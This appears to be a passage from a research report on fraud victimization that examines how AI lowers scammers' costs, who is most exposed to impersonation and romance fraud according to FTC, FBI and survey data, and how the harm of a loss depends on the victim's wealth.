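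Wealth alone doesn't make someone a good target, though. Herley points out that everyone knows who the richest people are, yet attacking them doesn't reliably make money, because the attacker must also be able to extract it. Only a limited number of wealthier people are easy to persuade, and other criminals are looking for them too. A gang would have reason to move on to people with less if it had spare capacity and a cheap way to collect, but not if it were short of accounts. Both objections therefore depend on whether conversations or payments are the scarcer resource.

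Official complaint data slightly support the richer-target account. In 2025 the losses in the FTC's database grew faster than the number of fraud reports, so the average loss per report rose from under $5,000 to about $5,300. But a few very large investment losses can raise that average, and someone who loses $50 has little reason to file a complaint, so small frauds could increase greatly without showing up in the data.

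### Defenses get cheaper too

Herley suggested in 2012 that defenders could flood scammers with false targets, and chatbots now make that practical. Satyam and colleagues found that scamming became unprofitable in their model when decoys made up 55 to 60 percent of a scammer's contacts. Below that level, the scammer still succeeded with about half of the real victims he reached. Decoys helped mostly by taking up his time.

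Decoys help less as the fraudster's time gets cheaper. In the invented example, 8 percent of the better-off group would pay. At $100 a conversation, the fraudster breaks even when 5 percent of the people he contacts pay, so 60 decoys for every 100 real people would be enough to remove his profit. At $1 a conversation, it would take 159 decoys for every real person. Decoys could still be used to identify and report the fraudster's accounts, the part of the business where AI has lowered costs least.

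Scale also makes criminals easier to notice. Herley observes that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competitors. AI can vary the wording of each message, but *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* argues that thousands of accounts under automated control still behave alike, and that they make transactions in conspicuous bursts because they must cash out before they are banned. These signals help customers only if their bank or phone company looks for them, so cheaper defenses could leave the customers of weaker firms as the most attractive targets.

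### Is the spread into new languages visible yet?

South Africa is a useful case because most people there speak a language that AI handles less well. Gibson (2026) reports in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu* that only 8.7 percent of South Africans speak English as their main language at home, while isiZulu has 15.1 million speakers and isiXhosa 10.1 million. On AfroBench, a test covering 64 African languages, leading models did much worse in those languages than in English on most tasks. Anna Collard of the security-training company KnowBe4 advises people who get a suspicious call to switch to their home language, because a synthetic voice or a distant operator will probably stumble.

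By this account, isiZulu speakers are protected because the models handle their language poorly, not because there are too few of them to target, since 15 million speakers are a large market. The protection is also incomplete, because most South Africans deal with banks and employers in English and scammers can still reach them that way. A language test also doesn't stop local gangs. An INTERPOL assessment that Gibson cites found organized scam centers in 72 percent of the 36 African countries it surveyed, with the heaviest concentration in southern and western Africa.

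Gibson's article also shows the barrier weakening. Microsoft's chief security adviser for Africa said in October 2025 that attackers were already using AI to fit phishing messages to local languages and cultures, and Collard expects the defense to weaken each year. But the article doesn't count scam messages by language, and much of it reflects the views of a company that sells security training. The interviews from the compounds are firmer evidence for larger languages, since workers there already rely on ChatGPT to translate, but the spread to small languages remains a prediction.

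### What would count as evidence

Some of the predictions about the mix of victims can be checked, mostly with data that agencies could collect cheaply. If poorer people are becoming worth a fraudster's time, victim surveys should show the share of low-income adults who have had a long exchange with a fraudster rising faster than the share of better-off adults who have. The surveys would have to ask about conversations as well as losses, because losses alone could rise if poorer people had become easier to persuade or more willing to answer. The typical loss should also fall or at least stop rising, measured by the median so that a few huge cases don't distort it. If the number of conversations rises sharply while low-income adults' share of them stays flat, fraudsters are probably spending the savings on richer targets.

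Scammers should also have more conversations that earn them nothing. In the GASA survey, nearly five people had interacted with a scammer for every one who had lost money or data. Herley's model implies that this ratio will rise as conversations cost scammers less, unless AI also persuades many more of those people to pay.

Fraud figures rarely include the language used, though it is easy to record. Complaint forms could ask which language the fraudster used, and phone companies could record the language of messages that customers forward to them as spam. If AI is making speakers of small languages worth targeting, fraud in those languages should grow faster than fraud in English, and fastest in the languages where AI models have recently improved. Equal growth in languages that AI still handles badly would suggest that local gangs are responsible instead.

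Herley's puzzle could also serve as a test. If scammers tell absurd stories to save labor, the share of scam emails naming a West African country should have fallen from the 85 percent in his sample, and the opening messages of long frauds should be getting more believable. The price of mule accounts would help explain the other measures. If it rises as scam conversations multiply, scammers are limited more by their ability to collect payments than by labor, and people with little money to steal may stay safer than the break-even formula suggests.

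## Who is most exposed to impersonation fraud?

US complaint data only partly support the familiar picture of an impersonation victim as an older person on the telephone. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), a yearly report to Congress, shows that, relative to population, adults aged 60 and over filed more fraud reports in 2024 than those aged 18 to 59 but were less likely to report losing money. About 74 percent of the older adults' reports mentioned no loss. The largest share of these described phone calls, mostly from criminals posing as the government or a well-known business, particularly Medicare (the public health insurance for older Americans), Amazon and banks.

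Older adults who did lose money lost more. In 2024, the median loss was $900 for people over 60 and $1,650 for people over 80, the highest of any age group. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) summarizes the FTC's October 2026 report on 2025. The median for everyone over 60 stayed at about $900, but for people over 80 it reached $2,000, up 38 percent from $1,450 in 2023.

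One likely reason older people report larger losses is that they have more to lose. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that baby boomers, now about 62 to 80, hold roughly 51 percent of the nation's wealth, while millennials hold 11 percent. The generation over 80 also holds about 11 percent, yet it reports the largest typical losses. But a generation's share of wealth depends on how many of its members are still alive, so it is a poor guide to how much money an individual 85-year-old has.

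Losses also depend on how the fraud begins. In 2024 older adults' median loss was $2,210 when the fraud began with a phone call and $650 when it began on social media, and people over 80 reported more losses from phone calls than from any other form of contact. By 2025 the medians were $3,000 for phone calls and $599 for social media. Part of the age gap would therefore remain even if young and old victims of the same call lost the same amount.

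Older adults are especially likely to report losing money to frauds that imitate an institution. Adjusted for population, they were five times as likely as younger adults to report a loss to a tech support scam, in which the criminal typically poses as Microsoft or another company and warns of a problem with the victim's computer. They were nearly three times as likely to report a loss to a prize or lottery scam, and 36 percent more likely to report one to a government impostor. They also reported more losses to romance fraud, but fewer to online shopping, job and investment scams. Investment scams still cost older adults the most in total because the individual losses are so large.

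The 2025 pattern is similar, though some gaps narrowed. Older adults were about 4.2 times as likely as younger adults to report a tech support loss and 2.1 times as likely to report a prize loss, but 14 percent less likely to report losing money to fraud overall. Government impostors took $448 million from older adults, a fifth more than in 2024, and business impostors took $422 million. In the usual method, as Almazora describes it, the caller claims that somebody has broken into the victim's account and tells the victim to "protect" the savings by wiring them, mailing cash or depositing it in a bitcoin machine. The caller sometimes also rehearses with the victim what to tell the bank's staff. The FTC notes that government and business impersonation increasingly overlap, since many criminals pose as both in one fraud.

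### What voluntary reports leave open

The FTC offers two explanations for why older adults file many no-loss fraud reports and report fewer losses. They may be better at avoiding loss when a fraudster approaches them, or more inclined to report a fraud that cost them nothing. Complaints can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows how often fraudsters approached each age group.

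Differences in reporting could even reverse the ranking of age groups. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* (Parti, 2023) surveyed 2,589 American adults online in October 2020 and found that victims aged 55 and over were less likely to report scams than younger victims. Suppose two age groups are the same size, and the older one files 86 loss reports for every 100 from the younger. If 5 percent of younger victims and 4 percent of older victims report (invented rates), there are 2,150 older victims for every 2,000 younger ones, so the older group is more affected despite filing fewer reports.

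Many reports also omit age. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), only about 46 percent of the 2025 fraud reports included one. Of those, 469,597 came from people over 60, and about 123,000 of these mentioned a loss. The FTC's 2025 report cites research by two economists, Grosz and Raval, who found that after the agency made its reporting website easier to use, reports rose, fewer people left their age blank, and the number of reports from older adults grew the most. An increase in reports from older adults can therefore reflect easier reporting rather than more fraud.

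In 2024, another person, such as an adult child, submitted about 16 percent of the FTC reports for people over 80, compared with 2 to 4 percent for adults under 70. When someone else reported for a person over 80, the median loss was $6,000, against $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Relatives may step in mainly when a loss is large enough to notice. If so, smaller losses among people who can't report for themselves would rarely reach the FTC.

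### A staged call from a false agency

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which they posed as an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older people around Chicago in late 2021. Because they ran the simulated scam themselves, they knew exactly how many people it targeted. The participants, whose average age was 85.6, belonged to a long-running study of aging and did not know about the experiment. Each was sent two letters, those with a working email address also got emails, and a live caller tried every participant's telephone twice. The caller said there was suspicious activity on the person's file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked whether the change was genuine.

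Most participants (441) neither answered nor called back. Another 97 spoke to the caller but were skeptical and shared no information. The remaining 106, or 16.4 percent, raised no doubts or supplied information. About 12 percent of all participants shared personal details, and close to 5 percent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American institutions use to check identity.

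The 16.4 percent is a share of everyone the researchers tried to reach. Among the 203 people who spoke to the caller, the share was 52 percent. The first round of calls reached 125 people, and the second reached another 61. A fraudster with an automated caller can keep trying at very little cost, which would raise exposure among people who miss one or two calls.

The published counts also make it possible to separate exposure from susceptibility for the 82 participants with dementia.

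| | With dementia (82 people) | Without dementia (562 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke to the caller | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Went along, of those who spoke | 15 (79%) | 91 (49%) |
| Went along, of everyone contacted | 15 (18%) | 91 (16%) |

People with dementia were less likely to get into a conversation but much more likely to comply once they were in one. These differences nearly cancel out, so dementia looks almost irrelevant in the bottom row. Nineteen conversations are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows how a low rate of conversation can hide high susceptibility. A criminal who got more of these people talking would deceive many more of them.

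Those who went along were about the same age as the skeptics, averaging 86.2 years against 85.8. The two groups did not differ measurably in income, education or loneliness either. Those who went along knew less about scams and answered 73 percent of the financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 80 percent for the skeptics. Only 6.7 percent of them recalled an earlier fraud, against 12.6 percent of the skeptics. That gap could be due to chance, but asking about past fraud in a survey would not have identified the most susceptible people.

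Yu and colleagues think real criminals would succeed more often, because their caller applied no pressure and named a fictitious agency. The participants were also mostly white and well educated. However, "going along" included some mild behavior, such as confirming that they had not changed an account, and the caller never asked for money. The experiment included no younger adults, so it can't show that older people are easier to deceive than younger people.

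### Cognitive decline

*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) compares susceptibility to phishing across ages. Over 30 days, the researchers sent 60 simulated phishing emails, each using the recipient's first name, to 182 adults aged 18 to 90 who did not know the emails were part of the study. Participants scored one point for opening any of the emails, one for clicking a link and one for submitting information. Scores rose with age, even after the researchers adjusted for education, income and computer literacy. The same people also rated 40 emails in a laboratory test, and older participants were worse at telling fraudulent emails from safe ones.

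The participants were healthy, and those over 55 had passed a cognitive test, so the age difference did not come from dementia. Older people with weaker working memory did worse only if they carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. That finding rests on 46 carriers and is barely statistically significant. The scoring also overstates susceptibility, because it counts people who opened an email and then deleted it.

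Risk may not keep rising as cognition worsens. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, questioned 101 older people in Kyoto about habits such as picking up the phone at once. Among the 50 with cognitive decline, those with milder decline gave answers that suggested greater vulnerability. The researchers suggest that people with more severe decline may be unable to follow the fraudster's story. However, the questionnaire was weak because answers to its nine questions were only loosely related (a consistency score of 0.34, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), and the researchers dropped three questions as a result. People with advanced decline may also misjudge their own habits.

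The Chicago results suggest a different explanation, that people with more severe decline have fewer conversations with strangers. Relatives probably matter as well. Parti describes a study of 53 cases of fraud and financial exploitation in which people victimized by strangers were more often childless and without relatives nearby than people victimized by someone they trusted. Fraud by strangers was most likely when impairment was mild and had not yet alarmed anyone. People at that stage still answer the phone and control a bank account, and no one else is monitoring their calls or their money.

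### Income, education and race

There is less evidence on other characteristics, and much of it combines attempts with losses. Parti reviews a telephone survey of 2,000 people over 60 in Arizona and Florida that separates the two. Men and better-educated respondents were more likely to have faced an attempted fraud, while older respondents and members of minorities were more likely to have become victims. Buying things remotely and having low self-control raised both risks.

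A survey of over 2,200 Americans about fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic found a similar pattern. People who considered themselves targets were nearly ten years younger than the others, and more often male, non-white, employed, well paid and holders of advanced degrees. Respondents could report only the attempts they recognized, so educated people may simply have noticed more of them. Online habits also explain part of the pattern. In another study in Parti's review, younger and more educated consumers were more often targets of internet fraud, but the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for time online and online shopping.

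The experiments add almost no evidence about race. In Chicago, nine of the thirteen Black participants who spoke to the caller went along with the call, compared with half of the white participants who spoke. With so few people, chance could easily produce that difference.

Income seems to predict which kind of fraud people fall for better than whether they fall for fraud at all. *Who Is Next?* (Kadoya, Khan and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which investment fraud victims had higher incomes and lottery fraud victims had lower ones. None of these studies counted how many long, tailored conversations scammers had with people at different income levels, so they can't be used to test the prediction that personalized fraud will spread to poorer people.

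### Japan's "special fraud"

Japanese police keep separate figures for "special fraud", in which criminals pose as relatives, officials or company staff, usually by telephone or post. The best-known form is the "It's me" call, in which a supposed son or grandson urgently needs money. Police recorded 14,498 cases in 2021, with an average loss of about two million yen, according to *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022). People aged 65 and over made up 88.2 percent of the victims in recorded cases, excluding companies, but less than a third of Japan's population.

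One study compared 56 older fraud victims who had gone to the police in Kyoto with 99 older people who had never been victims. Women made up 49 of the 56 victims and 61 of the 99 others. Victims were more likely to live alone and went out less often. Asked about their attitudes before the fraud, they also described themselves as more confident that nobody would scam them and quicker to answer calls and the door, but hindsight may have colored their answers.

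The 2021 study by Ueno and colleagues found that men's answers suggested greater vulnerability than women's. Both results could be right. If women living alone are more often at home to answer a landline, they could receive many more fraudulent calls and make up most of the victims even if men were easier to persuade. Neither study counted calls, so this is a guess.

Kadoya and colleagues found a different pattern in an online survey that asked 11,218 Japanese adults, with an average age of about 48, about three types of special fraud over the previous three years. Victims of refund fraud, in which a fake official talks the target through a cash machine "refund" that actually sends money out, tended to be older people with assets but lower incomes. Victims of false bills tended to be married men unhappy with their finances. People who lived with family were more often victims of each type,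 the opposite of the Kyoto finding.

The survey left out "It's me" calls, for which police data show mainly victims over 60. It also counted people as victims if they had encountered one of the frauds but lost nothing. Its overall rate of about 5 percent therefore combines exposure with susceptibility, and living with family may be associated with receiving more bills and calls rather than with believing them.

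Older people also recognize many impersonation attempts. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* reports interviews in Hong Kong in which some participants described callers who said "uncle" and waited for them to guess a name. One interviewee's rule was to hang up, because a real acquaintance would not ask them to guess. A criminal who has a relative's name and a copy of their voice does not have to ask, so this rule would not help.

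### Why studies disagree about age

Much of the disagreement about victims' ages arises because studies cover different types of fraud. A study dominated by online purchase fraud will find mostly younger victims, while a study of fake technicians or officials will find older ones. In the FTC's data, older adults are much less likely than younger people to report a shopping loss but several times more likely to report a tech support loss, so any single ranking by age depends on how many cases of each type a study includes.

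In Parti's sample, roughly 41 percent of respondents aged 55 and over were victims, compared with a little over half of those under 55. These rates are estimates based on group sizes implied by the paper's test statistics. The paper reports 12.9 percent for the older group and 35.3 percent for the younger, but those figures are shares of all respondents, and they exaggerate the gap because the sample included far more people under 55. Both estimated rates are well above Gallup's lifetime figure of 24 percent, so Parti's definition was probably broader.

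Estimates vary widely even for older people alone. A meta-analysis of 12 studies, cited by Yu and colleagues, put yearly victimization at about 1 in 18 older adults without cognitive impairment. All 12 studies relied on interviews, and the meta-analysis's reviewers rated each at moderate or high risk of bias. The staged call produced rates of 1 in 6 among everyone contacted and 1 in 2 among those who talked. The figures are compatible because the interviews covered actual frauds over a year, while the experiment measured responses to one approach.

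Unlike surveys, field experiments control for exposure by sending everyone the same number of messages. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues note that experiments which send simulated phishing emails to people's own inboxes have consistently found older people more susceptible. Laboratory results are more mixed. Older participants classified emails better in one test, and younger adults were more vulnerable to fake websites in another. Outside experiments, younger people spend more time where online fraud happens. Parti also found that older people who worked full-time were more likely to be victims than those who had retired, which also suggests that exposure matters.

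Younger adults probably encounter more online fraud, and older adults are probably somewhat more likely to act on any one message. The evidence that older adults are more likely to act comes from emails. None of these studies compared how younger and older people respond to the same impersonation call, so the effect of age on responses to a cloned-voice call is still unknown.

### Who is approached, deceived and loses most

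Online fraudsters most often reach heavy internet users and shoppers, who tend to be younger, educated and employed. Older people probably receive the most impersonation calls, at least from callers posing as officials, banks or technicians. This is less certain because it is based on complaints, and older people are more likely than younger people to report fraud attempts in which they lost nothing.

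When a fraudster reaches them, the people most likely to be deceived are probably those who know little about scams and those with cognitive impairment who still handle their own calls and money. Older adults as a group come next, based on evidence from phishing emails. Minority status may also raise the risk, but the evidence is one survey of older people in two states. Over a year and across all types of fraud, younger adults are victims at least as often as older adults because they face more attempts.

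People over 80 have the largest typical reported loss. This is the best supported of the three rankings in the complaint data, though it covers only losses that someone noticed and reported.

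## Who is most exposed to romance fraud?

Impersonation callers try to rush their targets into paying. Many now open with a false security alert, which exploits older adults' vigilance about their money, according to the FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025). Romance fraud gives the target weeks or months to check the story or talk to a friend, so the criminal needs someone who wants a relationship enough to keep writing back. Anyone with a phone number can get an impersonation call, but exposure to romance fraud depends largely on where people go to meet others and whether they answer strangers there.

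### How the fraud proceeds

*Romance Scams* (Chuang, 2021) outlines three stages: the profile, the grooming and the "sting", when the criminal starts taking money. The profile uses stolen photographs of someone attractive. According to *The online dating romance scam* (Buchanan and Whitty, 2013), the criminal soon claims to be in love, moves the conversation from the dating site to email or instant messages, and writes constantly. The CREST research center notes that online relationships are prone to "hyperpersonal" interaction, in which closeness and trust grow unusually fast.

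The scammer often asks first for something small, such as a phone or a webcam, to test whether the target will give anything. Larger requests follow, often supported by new invented characters, such as a "doctor" who writes that the supposed partner has had an accident and that somebody has to pay the hospital.

The fraud rarely ends after one payment. Sorell and Whitty's *Online romance scams and victimhood* discusses victims who keep sending money as planned meetings repeatedly fall through, and victims who pay even after the authorities have warned them. Chuang recounts interviews in which most victims struggled to separate the criminal from the invented lover, even after learning that the criminal was of a different race or sex. Some criminals exploit this with a second wave of the fraud, in which they admit the deception but claim to have really fallen in love, or pose as someone who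 can recover the lost money.

### Whitty's surveys

Much of the research on romance fraud victims comes from the psychologist Monica Whitty. For a 2013 paper, she and Tom Buchanan emailed more than 250,000 members of a matchmaking company's UK sites, which cater mainly to mature customers. Only 853 people, about one in 300, completed the questionnaire, but the invitation described it as a survey about online dating in general, so it did not specifically attract fraud victims. Of the 834 online daters who answered whether a romance fraudster had fooled them, 137 (16 percent) said yes, but only about 20 had lost money.

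To reach more people who had lost money, the researchers also posted an invitation on the forum of a volunteer-run support site for romance fraud victims. The 397 participants lived mostly in the United States. The main analysis covered 367 heterosexual participants, of whom 325 had been victims of the deception and 211 had lost money.

Buchanan and Whitty expected victims to be lonelier, more outgoing, more agreeable, more eager for new sensations, more romantic and less anxious than other people. In their two surveys, one of daters and one of forum users, only romantic beliefs made a measurable difference. Idealization, the expectation that the right partner will be nearly perfect, mattered most. Each extra point on that scale raised the odds of having been fooled by about 11 percent among the daters and 25 percent among the forum users.

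The researchers call this effect too small to be of much practical use. However, the percentages are for a one-point difference in score, and scores typically vary by about four points from the average. Among the daters, a score four points higher would raise the chance of having been fooled from about 16 to 23 percent. That difference is noticeable, but most people with high scores had still not been fooled, so a dating site couldn't use the scale to pick out future victims.

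The stronger result from the forum is harder to interpret. Its comparison group was 42 non-victims who visited a victim-support site. They averaged 8.1 on idealization, compared with 10.0 for dating-site members who had never been fooled, so part of the gap between them and the victims may arise because they were unusually unromantic.

The best-known profile of victims comes from a later survey, Whitty's *Do You Love Me?* (2016), which used a commercial online panel of 11,780 UK residents. It compared the panel's 200 romance fraud victims with 10,723 people who had never fallen for any mass-marketing fraud. Of the victims, 60 percent were women. About 63 percent were aged 35 to 54, 21 percent were younger and 16 percent were older.

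Victims were better educated than non-victims, although Whitty had predicted the opposite. They scored higher on sensation seeking and on urgency, the tendency to act rashly, and had a more addictive disposition. Whitty compares them to gamblers because they experience each stage of the scam as a near win. The paper's abstract describes victims as "more trustworthy", but its results section lists trustworthiness among the traits with no significant effect.

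Together, the characteristics in this survey distinguished victims from non-victims moderately well. The model had a Nagelkerke's R² of 0.354, where 0 means the characteristics don't help tell victims apart and 1 means they predict perfectly. Converted to the same scale, the scores of the six-trait models for the daters and the forum users are only about 0.05 and 0.14. But the 200 victims were under 2 percent of the people compared, so most people who fit the profile had never been victims.

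In Whitty's analysis of all the cyber-fraud victims in the same panel, victims also scored high on urgency and sensation seeking, but they tended to be older. Middle age therefore distinguishes romance fraud victims more than impulsiveness does.

### Are most victims women?

The surveys differ on whether men or women are more often victims. Whitty and Buchanan (2012) concluded in *Psychology Of The Online Dating/Romance Scams* that middle-aged women were not more likely to be victims, contrary to the statistics on reported cases. The dating-site survey shows a higher rate among men.

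| Dating-site members | Respondents | Fooled | Lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual men | 219 | 40 (18%) | 4 |
| Heterosexual women | 370 | 53 (14%) | 5 |
| Gay men | 124 | 31 (25%) | 9 |
| Lesbian women | 76 | 6 (8%) | 2 |

With the 37 bisexual respondents included, fraudsters had fooled 21 percent of the men and 13 percent of the women. The figure for men includes five whose friends or relatives thought they were victims but who disagreed.

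Women make up a larger share of victims in samples that depend more on people coming forward. They were 45 percent of those fooled in the dating-site survey, 60 percent of the romance victims in the general panel and 74 percent of those fooled in the support forum. The samples also differ in country and age, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, the forum is probably a better guide to who looks for support than to who gets deceived. Men may also be less willing to report. Ueno and colleagues offer this as one reason why Japanese men's answers suggested greater vulnerability to scams while women made up most of the recorded victims.

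The FBI does not break down its romance complaints by sex, so they can't be used to tell whether men or women are more exposed. Women may lose more money. Across both of Buchanan and Whitty's surveys, women who lost money reported larger losses than men did, although the median loss for both sexes was between £1,001 and £10,000.

The table also suggests that gay men face at least as much risk as heterosexual men. They were 15 percent of the respondents but nine of the 20 people who lost money. Twenty people are too few for a firm estimate, and all the gay men were members of one company's sites. However, police at the time assumed most victims were heterosexual women who were middle-aged or older, and Buchanan and Whitty warn that the crime may be especially under-reported in some groups.

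### Age in the complaint data

Victims in US complaints are older as a group than those in Whitty's panel. The table gives the FBI's 2025 figures for confidence and romance fraud, and the average calculated from them.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 393 | $3.1 million | $7,800 |
| 20–29 | 1,886 | $25.1 million | $13,300 |
| 30–39 | 2,501 | $42.5 million | $17,000 |
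| 40–49 | 3,010 | $74.6 million | $24,800 |
| 50–59 | 3,745 | $131.4 million | $35,100 |
| 60 and over | 10,188 | $584.0 million | $57,300 |

People over 60 filed 47 percent of the complaints that gave an age and reported 68 percent of the losses. These shares may overstate their risk, because the FBI does not adjust for population and the over-60 group is much larger than any ten-year age band. The category also includes the "grandparent" scheme, which adds older victims who were never in a romance. But complaints and average losses rise steadily from the twenties to the fifties, where these problems matter less.

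Other US data show a similar pattern. According to the FTC, older adults were "much more likely" than younger ones to report losing money to a romance scam in 2024. Their total reported losses to all types of fraud rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of reports of losses over $100,000, often to investment, romance or impersonation scams (FTC, 2025). The Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2026), which collects scam reports from consumers, ranks romance and friendship scams as the second-riskiest type for people aged 65 and over, but they are not in the top three for those aged 55 to 64.

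Several differences could explain why Whitty found mostly middle-aged victims. Her survey was British and predates these figures by nearly ten years, so the people who were 35 to 54 then are now in their mid-forties to mid-sixties. Her online panel may have missed older people who use the internet little. Complaint data overrepresent large losses, which are more common among people with savings. Older people may well lose the most to romance fraud without being the most likely to fall for it.

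Reported losses to romance fraud among people over 60 rose by half between 2024 and 2025, from $389 million to $584 million. Their romance fraud complaints rose by 34 percent, but their complaints of all kinds rose by 37 percent, so the increase in complaints doesn't show that criminals had turned to romance fraud in particular.

### Loneliness and life events

Loneliness had no independent effect in either of Buchanan and Whitty's surveys, although it is the most common explanation for romance fraud. On a standard loneliness scale, dating-site members who had been fooled by a fraudster averaged 48.1 and the others 46.3, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Forum users who had lost money averaged 48.7, compared with 44.8 for those who were fooled but lost nothing. But those who lost money answered after losing a supposed partner as well, so the fraud itself could have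 made them lonelier.

These surveys also can't show whether loneliness increases exposure, because they mostly compared online daters with other online daters. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 lonely people use dating sites, compared with 100 of every 1,000 other people, and that fraudsters deceive 10 percent of the users in both groups. Loneliness would triple the risk of becoming a victim, from 10 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000, but a survey of daters would show no difference between the groups.

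The same reasoning may explain the finding on education. Whitty suggests that better-educated people may use dating sites more, or may be overconfident about spotting a fraud. The earlier surveys fit the explanation that they use dating sites more slightly better, since 65 percent of the dating-site respondents had a degree, compared with 47 percent of those on the victims' forum. But the two groups lived mostly in different countries, so this comparison is weak.

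Bereavement and divorce could also raise exposure by bringing people back to dating sites, and a death may leave the survivor with insurance money or an inheritance. Whitty's surveys tested no hypotheses about either event, so the size of any effect is unknown. The nearest evidence is a 1997 study, cited by Buchanan and Whitty, in which single people scored higher on an index of vulnerability to consumer fraud. The index measured attitudes and knowledge, and the study did not count victims of romance fraud.

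Earlier abuse may be another factor. Whitty and Buchanan interviewed 20 victims and found that most of the women had previously been in a severely abusive relationship, while some men mentioned past mental health problems. The researchers did not interview a comparison group who had avoided the fraud, so they cannot show that either history is more common among victims.

Evidence on disability comes mainly from professionals. For *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, researchers interviewed clinicians and service providers who work with people with brain injuries. Most of the scams these professionals reported were romance scams, and they attributed their clients' vulnerability to isolation, unstructured time, trusting personalities and difficulty with planning and judgment. Clinicians see the clients who run into trouble, so their accounts are better evidence of how people fall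 victim than of how often it happens.

There is even less evidence on whether migrants are more exposed. Neither Whitty's surveys nor the FBI's tables compare migrants with other people. Migrants who live far from family may depend more on online company and have fewer people nearby to consult, but this is a guess.

### Causes and consequences

Age, sex and education cannot be consequences of the fraud, though differences in them may reflect exposure or willingness to come forward. Personality scores might be consequences, because Whitty measured personality after the fraud. She found that victims scored lower than non-victims on kindness, which included questions such as whether they phoned friends who were ill. One of her explanations is that criminals isolate victims from friends and family, who may be hard to win back. If so, the fraud would have caused the low scores.

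The same could be true of the addictive disposition, if months of daily messages and repeated promises made victims more likely to describe themselves as compulsive. *Mental States*, based on 18 interviews about scams in general, separates the traits and experience that people bring to a fraud from the biased thinking and emotional turmoil that fraudsters reinforce during it. A questionnaire completed after the fraud may pick up both.

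Idealization is more likely to precede the fraud than to result from it. Buchanan and Whitty argue that if the fraud had changed people's romantic beliefs, those who lost more money or suffered more distress should have changed most, but their scores were no different. This is reasonable but not proof, because the deception might shift all victims' beliefs by a similar amount. Measuring daters' traits when they join a site and following them for several years would be a better test.

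People who come forward may also differ from those who don't. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, a 2025 review, attributes the persistently low reporting of romance scams to embarrassment. Someone who is deeply ashamed may avoid both support forums and the police, and may deny having been scammed even in an anonymous survey.

### How romance-baiting changes the profile

Romance-baiting targets people who want company and have money to invest, so scam workers screen for wealth early on. The best available figures on its victims are the FBI's for cryptocurrency investment fraud, but these also include people who answered an advertisement or joined an investment group without being courted.

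People who report cryptocurrency investment fraud tend to be younger than those who report romance fraud. People aged 30 to 49 filed 40 percent of the cryptocurrency investment complaints that gave an age, compared with 25 percent of the romance complaints. People over 60 filed 28 percent of the cryptocurrency investment complaints and 47 percent of the romance complaints. About a fifth of the cryptocurrency investment complaints gave no age, so these shares are approximate.

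Cryptocurrency investment fraud causes much larger losses per complaint than romance fraud, averaging $86,000 versus about $25,000 among people in their forties and $202,000 versus $57,000 among people over 60. This suggests its victims are wealthier, but criminals also offer victims loans to increase their deposits, so a large loss does not always mean large savings.

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so most of the money lost to investment scams that begin with a feigned friendship or romance never appears in its romance fraud totals. In 2025 it recorded 61,559 complaints and $7.2 billion in losses for cryptocurrency investment fraud, compared with 23,159 complaints and $929 million for confidence and romance fraud. Nobody has published the share of the cryptocurrency losses that began with a feigned friendship or romance. If it were 10 percent, moving those losses into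 the romance category would raise its total to about $1.65 billion. At 30 percent, the total would more than triple.

Some frauds that combine romance and cryptocurrency stay in the romance category. About a quarter of romance complaints mention cryptocurrency, and these account for 42 percent of the category's losses. Which category a fraud falls into therefore depends partly on how the victim describes it and how an analyst interprets that description.

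The FTC's figures have a similar gap. People over 60 reported losing $1.06 billion to investment scams in 2025, often after contact on social media, according to Rijo. The contact method shows where the conversation began, but not whether the criminal courted the victim. AI can now do much of the courting, so more courtships may end in losses that the agencies count as investment scams.

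## What harm follows, and who pays for it?

Agencies record fraud losses in dollars, whatever category they put the fraud in. Dollars are a poor measure of harm because losing the same sum matters more to someone who has little money. People over 80 report the largest typical losses, but they may not suffer the most harm.

### How much does a dollar matter?

Economists often use logarithmic utility to compare losses between richer and poorer people. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth, so the harm depends only on the share of wealth lost. The harm equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the person's wealth before the loss to their wealth afterwards.

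Suppose a fraudster takes $900 from someone with $1,500 in savings and $50,000 from someone with $1 million. If we measure harm as the drop in the logarithm of savings, the first victim's harm is ln(1,500 ÷ 600), or about 0.916, and the second's is ln(1,000,000 ÷ 950,000), or about 0.051. The first victim suffers about 18 times as much harm, although the second lost about 56 times as much money.

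The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as wealth rises, and economists disagree about that.

| Value of an extra dollar | Harm of losing the $900, compared with losing the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 1/56 as much |
| Halves when wealth quadruples | A little over half as much |
| Halves when wealth doubles (logarithmic) | 18 times as much |
| Falls to a quarter when wealth doubles | 19,000 times as much |

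Anyone who ranks victims by dollars lost is using the top row, which is the hardest of the four to defend.

The comparison also depends on what counts as wealth. If each victim could draw on another $17,000, perhaps from relatives or a loan, the two losses would do equal harm. If each also had a pension worth $200,000, the $50,000 loss would do more than nine times as much harm as the $900 loss. But people who can't borrow can't use a future pension to pay this month's rent, so savings alone may be the better guide for them.

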